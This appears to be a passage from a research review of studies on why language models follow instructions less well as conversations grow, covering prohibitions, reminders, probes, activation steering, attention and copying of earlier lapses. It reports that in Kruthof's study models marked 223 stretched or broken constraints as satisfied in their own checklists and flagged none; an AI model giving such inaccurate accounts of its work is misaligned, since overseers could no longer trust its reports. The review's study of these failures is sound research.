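- The last added descriptions of similar length about monitoring equipment, with no cloud or security content. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B ran in this arm.

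In the best-known result, from the arm with no added text, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of summaries at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included a required incident number in every summary at every depth. With thirty trials at each depth, the estimates are rough, but compliance with the ban fell at all five steps, so the decline is unlikely to be chance.

Gamage concludes that models comply less with prohibitions as a conversation grows longer but continue to comply with requirements. Results for individual rules exist for only four models, and they fit that conclusion poorly. Gemma 4 31B never broke a rule in this arm. The table shows the other three models' compliance at turn 5 and turn 25.

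| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
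| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| No use of "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |

Nearly all of the decline came from models breaking the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral's case, the ban on code blocks. The models mostly obeyed the other prohibitions, including the ban on the first person, which Gamage had also rated as hard. Qwen often left out the required audit tag. Averaged over all six depths in this arm, only Mistral did worse on prohibitions than on requirements. Qwen obeyed 85% of prohibitions and 79% of requirements, and Nemotron obeyed 91% and 84%.

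The statistical evidence for decay is also less decisive than it looks. For Mistral, the reported p-value for the difference between the two kinds of rule is below 10⁻³³, but that test measures only whether prohibitions fail more often, which they could do at every depth without any decay. A separate test of whether the gap widens with depth gave much weaker evidence, with a p-value of 0.04.

A better explanation may be that these models normally use bullet points in long technical summaries. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) measured how likely Qwen2.5-7B was to use a word, then told it to avoid that word. The model broke the ban in about 5% of samples when the word was unlikely and 44% when it was likely. In coding, *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) found compliance above 99% for constraints that matched a model's habits and about 9 points lower for those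 that went against them. People seldom forbid what a model would never do, so many prohibitions go against a habit. This alone could make them fail more often than other instructions.

Other evidence counts against a simple rule about prohibitions and requirements. When Vasileva gave models instructions that couldn't all be followed, they followed a ban on digits more often than a conflicting requirement. But in another combination, they favored a demand to include something concrete over a demand to avoid something abstract, by 73% to 0%. The code comment in McMillan's test was also a requirement, yet compliance with it tended to fall during a session.

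Repetition in the model's own replies may also help it follow requirements. Once several replies have begun with "STATUS:", the context contains examples of that opening for the model to copy. A reply that avoids bullet points leaves no such obvious pattern, while one that uses them gives the model a violation to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this effect from a weakening of the original rule. A researcher could do so by replacing the model's earlier replies with compliant ones and testing it again at turn 25.

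#### Turns, tokens or the content of the text?

In Gamage's analysis, the number of tokens predicted failure, but the number of turns had no detectable effect after controlling for tokens. This suggests that the amount of text matters more than the number of exchanges. But in the arm with neutral tool descriptions, the extra text accounted for only 38% of the added failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. The rest depended on the content of the cloud-tool descriptions. Results for individual rules aren't available for either model, so the cause of Mistral's decline is unknown.

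Gamage attributes the decline to attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its context, but did not measure attention in the study. Gamage ran all twelve models through an online service that doesn't expose attention, although six are open models that a researcher could examine directly.

The eight models without detailed records varied widely. GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so its compliance on this measure could not fall further. With no added text, the share of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries that broke at least one rule rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25. For GPT-4.1, the share moved up and down with no clear trend, from 10% to 3%.

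Gamage chose formatting rules because a program can check them, and treats them as stand-ins for prohibitions such as "never disclose a password". The two kinds of rule are worded similarly, but developers may train models specifically to protect passwords, whereas they have little reason to discourage bullet points. The model also read the rules from a file it opened with a tool, and a rule in the system prompt might hold up better. The study is good evidence that some instructions lose their effect in an ordinary session, but it does not estimate how quickly safety rules would do so.

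### Remembering a rule without following it

If models break old instructions because they can no longer find them in the context, they should also fail to repeat those instructions when asked. Two studies tested this by copying the conversation at various points and asking the model in the copy to state its constraints. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it could not act as a reminder there.

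Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with five to eight firm constraints each and asked for a proposal. Some runs ended after one answer, while others lasted six turns, in which the user either said only "Continue" or made demands such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". This design separates the effect of more turns from the effect of pressure to change the proposal.

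What the user said affected compliance more than the number of turns did. A model judge scored how well the proposals kept to the constraints, on a scale from 0 to 4. Scores were about a third of a point lower when the user applied pressure than when the user said "Continue". Scores after one answer and after six neutral turns differed by only about a tenth of a point, although different judges scored some of the runs in that comparison.

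The models could still repeat their constraints almost perfectly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the share of pressured runs in which a model knew the constraints but did not fully follow them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%, so the exact rates are unreliable. In most of the failures Opus found, the model stretched a constraint rather than plainly breaking it. But human raters, who did not know which condition a proposal came from, found a clear violation in 7.7% of the single answers and 36.6% of the pressured ones.

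The timing doesn't look like gradual forgetting either. Kruthof had two models' proposals scored after every turn. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's adherence dropped sharply when the pressure began at turn 2 and then levelled off, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. The longest conversation filled only 6.3% of the context window.

The models may have treated the latest request as more important. If a brief limits the size of a study and the user later asks for another component, a model might reasonably take the new request as permission to exceed the limit. But then we would expect it to mention the change. The models' final answers included checklists of the constraints, and in 229 cases the checklist covered a constraint that the judge said the proposal had stretched or broken. The models marked 223 of these as satisfied and flagged none.

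Kruthof's results also weaken the case for a general problem with prohibitions. Prohibitions had the lowest failure rate of eight kinds of constraint, at 2.5% of checks, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. A language model assigned constraints to these categories, so the figures are approximate.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models under less pressure. Each conversation had one lasting constraint, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, followed by related questions that didn't mention it. A response passed only if it satisfied the constraint and answered the current question.

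The average pass rate fell only slightly, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12. Of the 875 responses, 79 failed, and in 70 of those the model could still state the constraint when asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, but the other models could also state the constraint in 27 of their 32.

In a smaller test of the remaining six models, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. At turn 50, the models recalled every numerical constraint but satisfied only 79.2% of them. All five failures involved counting something within the response, which suggests an inability to count more than a fading instruction.

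In both studies, "remembered" means only that the model could state its constraints correctly when asked. That request directs the model to the constraints, while ordinary questions don't. A correct answer therefore shows that the instruction was still available in the context, but not that it influenced the response that failed to follow it.

#### Two hundred turns of noise

*Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (Ma and Liu, 2025) provides the strongest apparent evidence against forgetting. The researchers gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts or rules, such as a project's codename. Each later message contained 400 to 800 words of irrelevant and sometimes contradictory text. GPT-4o still had all 12 right at turn 142, when the researchers stopped testing it, and DeepSeek had them right through turn 200.

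The test gave the models a lot of help remembering the original items. At each turn, they had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on those items, and GPT-4o often restated them word for word, so the latest copy was never far back in the context. The test mostly measured recall, and nothing in it encouraged a different way of writing, as a request for a long report encourages bullet points.

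Ma and Liu's study is good evidence that irrelevant text doesn't erase facts that a model keeps using, but it doesn't conflict with the declines in compliance found elsewhere. Recall and compliance differed even within the study. In a separate test with no long conversation, GPT-4o wrote 326 words when asked for 1,000.

### What does repeating the instruction restore?

Repeating an instruction partly restores compliance. Repetition should restore it fully if compliance fell only because the instruction had faded, and should make little difference if the model could not carry out the instruction or consistently gave something else priority.

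Laban and colleagues tried two ways of repeating split instructions. In one, the user restated every piece in a final message. In the other, the user repeated all earlier pieces each time a new one arrived.

| How the instruction arrives | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete original | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| In pieces over several turns | 50.4% | 59.1% |
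| In pieces, then all restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| In pieces, with earlier ones repeated each turn | 61.8% | 65.3% |

Repeating all the pieces of the request in a final message recovered about half of what the models had lost. Forgetting the pieces cannot explain the remaining loss, because they were all in that message. GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the pieces in a fresh conversation and 76.6% when it received them again at the end of an old one. The 14-point difference most likely comes from the model's own earlier answers, which were still in the context. The researchers recommend starting a new conversation with a summary of the request, which removes those answers as well as repeating the instruction.

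For lasting constraints, the benefit of a reminder depends on the model. Kruthof had models review the brief after turns 2 and 4. The share of runs in which the model knew the constraints but did not fully follow them fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. When Zhu and Yuan restated the rule after a failure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered fully in 75% of its 12 cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53% of its 47.

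Gamage also recommends repeating the rules and says this restores compliance, but reports no trials of it. The recommendation is plausible given the other results, but the differences between models are a reason to test it on the model in question.

The effect of a single reminder may not last. In a counting task, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested one reminder after a model's first error. Eight of 15 runs recovered for at least five steps, but four of those eight later went wrong again. With a reminder at every step, the model made no errors, and the reminder worked better than neutral text of the same length. These numbers are small, and the reminder used information an ordinary user would not have.

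Regular reminders also reduced drift in *Drift No More?* (2025), which measured how far responses moved from those of a reference that stayed on task. Drift levelled off even without reminders, so a long conversation need not lead to total loss of compliance. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) found tentative evidence that reminding a model by restating its character description in full works modestly better than telling it to remember the description.

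Repeating an instruction can cause errors when the user has changed it. Zhu and Yuan tested a system that automatically repeated the original constraint to the model. If the user had replaced that constraint, the model followed the outdated version in 74.3% of cases. Updating the stored constraint eliminated the problem.

Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation for most of these failures, provided the instruction is still in the context. Models can usually repeat the instruction, and a reminder would fix more of the failures if losing the text were the only problem. A better explanation is that the instruction has less influence on what the model writes, and repeating it restores some of that influence. In a small experiment consistent with this account, giving extra weight to the system prompt inside a small Qwen model seemed to keep more conversations in French, as instructed, but *A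 Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports the difference as a trend, not a significant effect.

Unwillingness is harder to establish. A model that breaks a rule right after a reminder may be unable to follow it, as with exact counts, or may be copying its own earlier mistakes. Giving the model the same task and rule in a fresh conversation would test the first possibility, and replacing its earlier replies with compliant ones would test the second. If the model complied in both cases but still broke the rule whenever the user pressed for something more impressive, the best explanation would be that it gives the newer request priority. Llama's results in Kruthof's study are consistent with that, but nobody has yet run all of these comparisons on Llama.

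## What happens inside the model when it follows an instruction?

Two models can comply equally often even if one uses a single process for every instruction and the other uses separate processes for word limits, banned words and JSON. The first is more likely to follow a new kind of instruction. When compliance fades, the best fix also depends on the cause. If a model has stopped using an early instruction, strengthening that instruction should help, but if it is copying its own earlier mistakes, deleting them might work better.

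Researchers can record and change any number an open model computes as it runs. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or GPT-5.5, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

### Probes and steering

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. After each layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers called activations, of which Llama 3.1 8B uses 4,096. This list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, and researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to something meaningful.

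A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from the activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bürger and colleagues recorded activations while small models processed true and false statements, then trained a probe to tell the two apart. The middle layers of Llama 3 8B worked best. To study compliance, researchers label responses as passes or failures instead. The probe learns a weight for each activation:

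probe score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations, w₁ to wₙ are the weights and b is a constant. A high score predicts compliance. The weights together define a direction.

A probe can read information that the model never uses. A car's speedometer tracks its speed, but pushing the needle doesn't make the car go faster. Steering is the equivalent of pushing the needle. Researchers add a direction to the activations while the model is writing:

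h′ = h + αD

where h is the original list of activations, D is the direction and α sets the size of the push. If the output changes as expected, and changes more than it does after a push of the same size in a random direction, then D has some influence on what the model does.

### A direction that predicts success

In *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (2024), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues looked for a direction that separates successful responses from failures. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, including two versions of Llama 2. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

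The probes scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on tasks that were not in their training data, but only about 0.5 on new kinds of instruction. For example, a probe trained on banned words and keyword counts would be no use for predicting compliance with a sentence limit. Using 23 kinds of instruction did not make the probes work on new kinds.

This is what we would expect if models handled each kind of instruction separately, but it could also happen if the probes only recognised the kind of instruction. Success rates ranged from 14% to 100% depending on the kind, so a probe could do well this way. If all the responses were scored together, a predictor that knew only the kind of instruction and its usual success rate would get between 0.79 and 0.92, which is no worse than the probes. It would also be useless on a new kind of instruction. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models contain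 any signal of success, whether general or specific.

Steering gives somewhat more evidence that the direction controls compliance. Adding it to the activations raised compliance by 2 to 6 points, more than adding random directions did. If the direction controlled compliance, subtracting it should also have lowered compliance more than random directions did, but it did not clearly do so.

Heo and colleagues also found that the direction was more closely related to how a prompt was phrased than to how difficult the task or the instruction was. If this holds up, it would be an important link between the wording gap and the model's internal workings. But the finding is based on 20 prompts with one kind of constraint, tested on the two Llama 2 models, and it needs a much larger replication.

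### Steering towards a particular constraint

Instead of seeking one direction for success, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, computed a separate direction for each instruction. They gave a model pairs of prompts such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a request for JSON. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, averaged the differences over many pairs and scaled the result to a length of 1:

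v = average of (activations with the instruction − activations without it)

u = v ÷ length of v

Averaging over many requests removes most of what is specific to one topic, such as Messi, and leaves what the requests for JSON have in common. For formatting instructions, the researchers then pushed the activations along the direction u just far enough to match their average level when the instruction is present. If activations average 8 along u with the JSON request, and a new prompt without it measures 3, the push is 5.

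The tests used Phi-3 Mini, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2. Without a written formatting instruction, the models met the constraint about 10% of the time by coincidence, and steering raised this to about 30%. So these directions influence the output, but much less than written instructions, which alone produced 60% to 90% compliance. Adding steering to the written instruction noticeably increased compliance in two of the four models.

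Some directions had a larger effect when applied more strongly. With a direction computed from requests to be brief, Phi-3's plot for a film shrank from 324 words to 81 at a strength of 20, and to 23 at a strength of 40. Other directions failed. The one for ending with a given sentence was an average over many examples, so it couldn't contain the particular sentence each user wanted.

The direction computed from "ensure the word *w* does not appear in the answer" made *w* more likely, not less, so Stolfo and colleagues had to compute the direction for including the word and subtract it. The activations that accompany a ban evidently carry the banned word itself, and on their own they make it more likely. This may help explain Rana's finding that models break bans on words they were already likely to use, although nobody has connected the two results experimentally.

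Directions from an instruction-tuned Gemma model also improved compliance in the base version, which had only learned to predict text. For the smaller Gemma, they worked better than directions from the base model itself. The base model could already respond to these directions, so instruction tuning may partly strengthen existing connections.

Steering can raise compliance even when researchers have not found the right direction. *Who is In Charge?* tested steering meant to make models follow system instructions over user instructions. The steering instead increased compliance with whichever instruction the model already seemed more likely to follow, and random directions raised compliance too.

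### One mechanism or many?

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) make the most direct attempt to count the mechanisms behind instruction following in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B on nine tasks, including word counts, JSON, banned words, sentiment and formality. They trained a specialist probe for each task and a general probe on all nine. If one process checked every constraint, the general probe should do about as well as the specialists.

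The general probe did somewhat worse than the specialist probes. Averaged over layers and positions in the text, it was right 72% of the time for Llama, 68% for Gemma and 63% for Qwen, compared with 76%, 75% and 71% for the specialists. Specialist probes transferred to some related tasks but not to others. In Llama, the topic probe reached 78% to 87% on sentiment and banned words.

The researchers then removed the information that one task's probe relied on and measured the damage to another task's probe:

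normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ (accuracy before − 0.5)

A fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% gives 0.5, which means the probe lost half its advantage over guessing. Removing the general probe's information harmed most specialist probes only slightly. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models coordinate many separate skills and have no universal mechanism for following instructions.

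Their data can't fully support that conclusion, because the models didn't write the responses during the test. The researchers pasted in existing text, half of which didn't follow the instruction. To create a failure for "write five words", they attached a good 20-word sentence written for a different request. The probes therefore measured whether a model's activations register a mismatch between a request and a text. A model might use many skills to recognise mismatches and still have one process that makes it act on requests. The researchers call the removal step causal, but they measured its effect on other probes, not whether the model then followed fewer instructions.

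The pasted responses also undermine a finding about timing. Probes performed at chance before the response began and improved sharply once it was under way, which the researchers interpret as a lack of planning. But the probes had to be at chance before the first word, because the activations at that point reflected only the prompt, which carried no clue about whether the researchers would attach a good or bad response. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that when models write their own answers, activations from the end of the prompt can help predict success, although it studies success at tasks in general.

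*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) offers a middle position based on interventions inside the model. It finds that models represent the instruction in a fairly small part of the network, and that this representation selects which of several later pathways carries out the task. Instruction following would then be partly shared across kinds of instruction and partly specific. A failure in the shared representation could affect many kinds of instruction, while a failure in one pathway would affect only the kinds that use it.

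The evidence from inside the models slightly favors many specific processes with some shared parts. This may not hold for much larger models, because the largest model in Rocchetti and Ferrara's comparison, with 8 billion parameters, had the best general probe and the smallest gap between general and specialist probes.

#### What a probe can miss, and what it can invent

A probe may fail to transfer between two kinds of instruction even when the model follows both through the same process. A linear probe detects only one direction, so if that process represented compliance along one direction for word counts and another for tone, a probe trained on word counts would fail on tone. This is a realistic worry because *Patches of Nonlinearity* found that instruction representations are easy to separate with a linear probe but affect the rest of the model in non-linear ways.

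A successful probe can also mislead. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies conflicts between instructions in Llama 3.1 8B, points out that we should expect to find a readable direction, because a model that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes the other must differ internally between the two cases. Its best probe scored 0.97, but surface features of the prompts accounted for about 0.80 of that, so 0.80 is a fairer baseline than chance. The title of *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a similar problem.

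A good way to avoid these traps is to change only the instruction and compare a model that follows instructions with one that doesn't. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) does this with two versions of a robot-control model and 256 scenes. Each scene contains several objects, and the image is identical whichever object the instruction names, so a probe can't identify the target from the image alone. If the probe can identify the target equally well in the version that ignores instructions, having the information is not enough to make a model act on it. The same comparison would be valuable for chatbots.

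### Does the instruction lose attention?

The most popular explanation for fading compliance is that the model pays less attention to the instruction as text accumulates. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives every token in the context a weight. The weights for a given step add up to 1, and tokens with more weight contribute more to the model's next activations. For the token at position t, the weight on an earlier token j is

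αₜⱼ = exp(sₜⱼ) ÷ [exp(sₜ₁) + exp(sₜ₂) + … + exp(sₜₜ)]

The score sₜⱼ measures how well token j matches the head's query at step t. It equals (qₜ · kⱼ) ÷ √d, where the query qₜ and the key kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the head computes from the activations of the token at step t and token j, respectively.

Because attention weights must add up to 1, adding tokens reduces the weight left for earlier ones. Suppose a system prompt has 100 tokens. If every token has the same score, the system prompt gets 10% of the attention when the context holds 1,000 tokens and 1% when it holds 10,000. If each system-prompt token gets ten times the weight of any token outside the prompt, the system prompt's share falls from 53% to 9% over the same increase in context length.

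But training could plausibly teach a model to prevent this dilution. At 10,000 tokens, each system-prompt token would need 110 times the weight of each other token to keep the system prompt's share at 53%. Because weight grows exponentially with score, the scores of system-prompt tokens would have to rise by only 2.4 relative to the others.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured both compliance and attention in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French", and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, they swapped in a test question and scored the answer with a program. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 both drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. Llama also began to follow the other copy's instruction, which it could infer only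 from that copy's messages.

The researchers measured attention to the system prompt by adding up the weights on it in one head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, over 12 conversations. The share of attention on the prompt stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If added text simply diluted attention, the share would decline smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it. The researchers suggest that a model's own text stays close to its system prompt in the space of activations, while text from another speaker introduces new directions that compete for attention. They prove a version of this for a simplified model. Their explanation would fit Gamage's finding that the content of added text can matter as well as its length.

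Li and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that attention and compliance fall together. They then changed the attention weights in Llama 2 70B with a method called split-softmax. The method replaces the system prompt's share of attention, π, with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to compensate. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

Split-softmax made the model follow its system prompt more closely but lowered its score on a general knowledge test. When the two methods lowered that score by a similar amount, split-softmax worked better than repeating the system prompt in early rounds but worse in later ones.

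This experiment is good evidence that attention to an instruction affects compliance. It doesn't prove that compliance fades because attention is lost, since extra attention could compensate for some other problem. Researchers could test this more directly by restoring each reply's attention share to its first-round level, no higher, and checking whether compliance also returned to its first-round level. They could also lower the share in the first round and see whether the model began to drift immediately. Another limitation is that the models are old, and there is no comparable measurement for the large models people use now.

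More recent work often assumes the attention explanation. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes fading to three attention problems and proposes a system that keeps lasting instructions in a separate store. When the researchers removed the store, the score for following those instructions fell from 8.18 to 1.95. But the rest of the system drops older messages that seem irrelevant to the current question, and an instruction such as "start every reply with O" seems irrelevant to most questions. Removing the store could therefore delete the instruction from the context. The result shows that keeping an instruction in the context is useful, but it doesn't test whether models lose attention to one that is still there.

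### Copying earlier lapses

If several replies in a conversation have broken an instruction, a model trained to predict text may well break it again. Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested this in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* by writing the instruction-breaking replies themselves.

In the simplest version, a user asks the model to answer every question in the conversation with "USA". The researchers then insert 1 to 50 exchanges in which the assistant answers "EU", and ask a new question. Other versions use varied answers, such as French translations when the user had asked for Russian. For some of the 13 models, the table shows how often each still followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths of inserted history.

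| Model | One fixed answer | Varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 32% |
| Average of all 13 | 27% | 43% |

With fixed answers, only six of the models still followed the instruction more than half the time after three inserted lapses. Dilution can't plausibly explain the failures, because three short exchanges add very little text. In longer conversations, the effect of the lapses is harder to separate from dilution, since each inserted lapse also pushes the instruction further back.

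Varied answers were harder to override. In follow-up tests, three models readily copied one-word answers even when they had to read the question to choose the word. They resisted better when the inserted replies were varied sentences unrelated to the question. How repetitive the lapses are therefore seems to matter more than whether the model has to engage with each question.

Compliance also depended on what the instruction said. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time, but instructions to repeat the opposite statements only 6% of the time. In the second case, the inserted replies and the model's training both conflicted with the instruction. Written reasoning raised GPT-5.2's compliance with fixed answers from 17% to 64%, and Hermes 4 70B's from 2% to 68%, though Hermes sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning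 and then gave the wrong one.

Asking a model what it will do is a poor substitute for experiments like these. When Camassa and Shiller asked each model to predict whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern, Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted its next answer only 21% of the time. It usually predicted that it would copy the lapses, but it did not copy them.

The inserted lapses are a harsher test than most real conversations, where a model breaks an instruction in some replies and follows it in others. The user in these transcripts also never objects to the wrong answers, so a model might reasonably infer that the user no longer minds. Still, this is stronger evidence than a correlation between past and present failures, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly.

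However, copying can't fully explain fading. Llama 3.3 70B resisted copying fixed lapses almost perfectly, and varied ones better than any other model. Yet it broke far more rules late in Gamage's conversations than early, and it was the worst in Kruthof's study at following constraints it could still repeat. Something other than its own earlier mistakes must account for much of the decline, at least in that model.

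## Is compliance one general tendency or many separate skills?

Researchers can also look for a general tendency by comparing how different models behave, which works for commercial models as well as open ones. If compliance is one tendency, a model that follows word limits better than other models should also be better at preserving a JSON file or leaving comments out of code. A model's score on one kind of instruction should predict little about its scores on the others if compliance is a set of separate skills.

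To test this, researchers can score many models on two kinds of instruction and correlate the scores. A high correlation isn't enough, because more capable models do better at almost everything. A partial correlation removes the part that a measure of ability accounts for:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AG × r_BG) ÷ √[(1 − r_AG²) × (1 − r_BG²)]

If two compliance scores correlate at 0.64 and each correlates with a measure of ability at 0.8, the partial correlation between them, controlling for ability, is zero. Ability then accounts for all the agreement between the two scores.

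### Do the same models comply best everywhere?

*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 7,344 translation requests with constraints such as keeping a JSON structure intact, using glossary terms or matching a level of formality. It also reported the models' scores on IFEval and on IFBench, a later test with less familiar constraints that a program can check.

Across all 15 models, the ranking for compliance in translation correlated at 0.92 with the IFEval ranking and 0.87 with the IFBench one. But the models ranged from one with 0.8 billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, so differences in size could produce most of this agreement. Among the eight models that complied best in translation, the correlations were only about 0.65 and 0.55, and with so few models, either could be due to chance.

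The separate scores for translation quality allow a rough check on the role of ability. The quality ranking correlates at 0.96 with the ranking for compliance in translation and at 0.90 with the IFEval ranking. Controlling for quality leaves a partial correlation of about 0.47 between the two compliance rankings. This may reflect a shared tendency beyond ability, but 15 models are too few to rule out a correlation of zero. Translation quality is also an imperfect measure of ability, because breaking an instruction can make the translation worse.

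A model can be better at compliance in one setting than in others. Hy-MT2 7B, one of the specialist translation models, scored 83.1% for compliance in translation, ahead of the much larger Gemma 4 31B at 79.6%. On IFBench it scored 35.3%, well behind Gemma's 48.7% and no better than the 1.8-billion-parameter model in the same family.

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* controls for ability one question at a time. Qwen3.5 models of five sizes first did ordinary tasks, then received instructions to choose a wrong option, report the opposite of a text's sentiment or give twice the answer to a sum. The failure rate counts only the questions a model can answer:

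failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the ordinary one

The second instruction asks for an answer other than the correct one, so a correct answer counts as a failure. On a set of reading questions, the smallest model failed 95.7% of the time and the largest 4.2%. Failures also fell steeply with size on the other two tasks, as we would expect if a general tendency to comply grew with scale. But on one set of arithmetic problems, the 27-billion-parameter model ignored the instruction more often than the 9-billion one, although it could solve 97% of the problems. All five models come from one family, so the study can't separate a tendency to comply from other effects of size.

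Compliance and ability can also move in opposite directions. *Metric Calculating Benchmark* (2025) found that the reasoning model QwQ beat GPT-4o on final answers but followed the required format less well than some models with 7 billion parameters. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), training on instruction following improved results on agent tasks and long dialogues but lowered some general ability scores. These results rule out the idea that compliance is just ability, but they don't show that it is one general tendency.

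Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain scores on many tests. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) applied it to older models and labelled one dimension instruction following. But the tests most closely tied to that dimension were TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and SQuALITY, which involves summarising stories. Neither is mainly a test of compliance, so the label is doubtful.

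### Instructions that go against habit

Another test is whether a model that follows one instruction against its habits also follows others. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Each type reverses something that training normally rewards. One asks for code without comments, another asks for text with a set number of typing errors, and a third tells the model to get exactly five of ten easy questions wrong. Language models scored the answers, and in validation their scores matched human-verified ones 98% of the time.

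The table gives English scores on four of the types for five of the 22 models.

| Model | Code without comments | Unusual formatting | Deliberate errors in text | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.9% | 68.4% | 88.4% | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.1% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.0% | 71.7% | 68.2% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 29.3% | 39.5% | 73.1% |
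| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 85.4% | 21.7% | 35.7% | 21.9% |

The correlations between types of instruction vary widely. Across all 22 models, scores for putting deliberate errors in text correlate at 0.87 with scores for following an instruction that changes partway through a conversation. Scores for writing code without comments and for giving deliberately wrong answers correlate at only 0.01. A strong general tendency should produce a clear positive correlation for both pairs. The 0.87 correlation could also come from ability, since the more capable models did better on both types.

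The correlation is low partly because the coding scores all fall between 62% and 86%, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, Qwen3 235B Instruct was third best at writing code without comments and third worst at giving deliberately wrong answers, which is hard to explain with one general tendency.

The same Qwen model ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth on the reversed instructions, so its high IFEval rank was probably due partly to requests that matched its default behavior. Reasoning before answering helped. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B scored 54% overall in English, compared with 40% for the non-reasoning version.

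The researchers acknowledge that many of these requests have little practical use, and compare them to IQ test puzzles. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score much higher. The uneven pattern across types matters more here than the scores, and it is evidence for separate skills.

### What other traits suggest

Researchers have also asked whether language models have stable dispositions of any kind, such as a personality or an attitude to risk. In the most sceptical of these studies, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models personality and risk tests designed for people.

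Good personality questionnaires include reversed items. An anxious person agrees with "I worry about things" and disagrees with "I keep my cool", while someone who simply favours high numbers agrees with both. On a scale from 1 to 5, with f as the average answer to ordinary items and r as the average answer to reversed ones,

trait = 3 + (f − r) ÷ 2

bias = (f + r) ÷ 2 − 3

A model that answers 4 to everything gets a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. Five of the models gave the same answer to every personality item. Across five personality traits, bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% among about 21,000 people. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, but as a group they were still more biased than people.

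On questionnaires with few or no reversed items, models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, which could be mistaken for a consistent personality. The correlation fell to about zero on balanced questionnaires.

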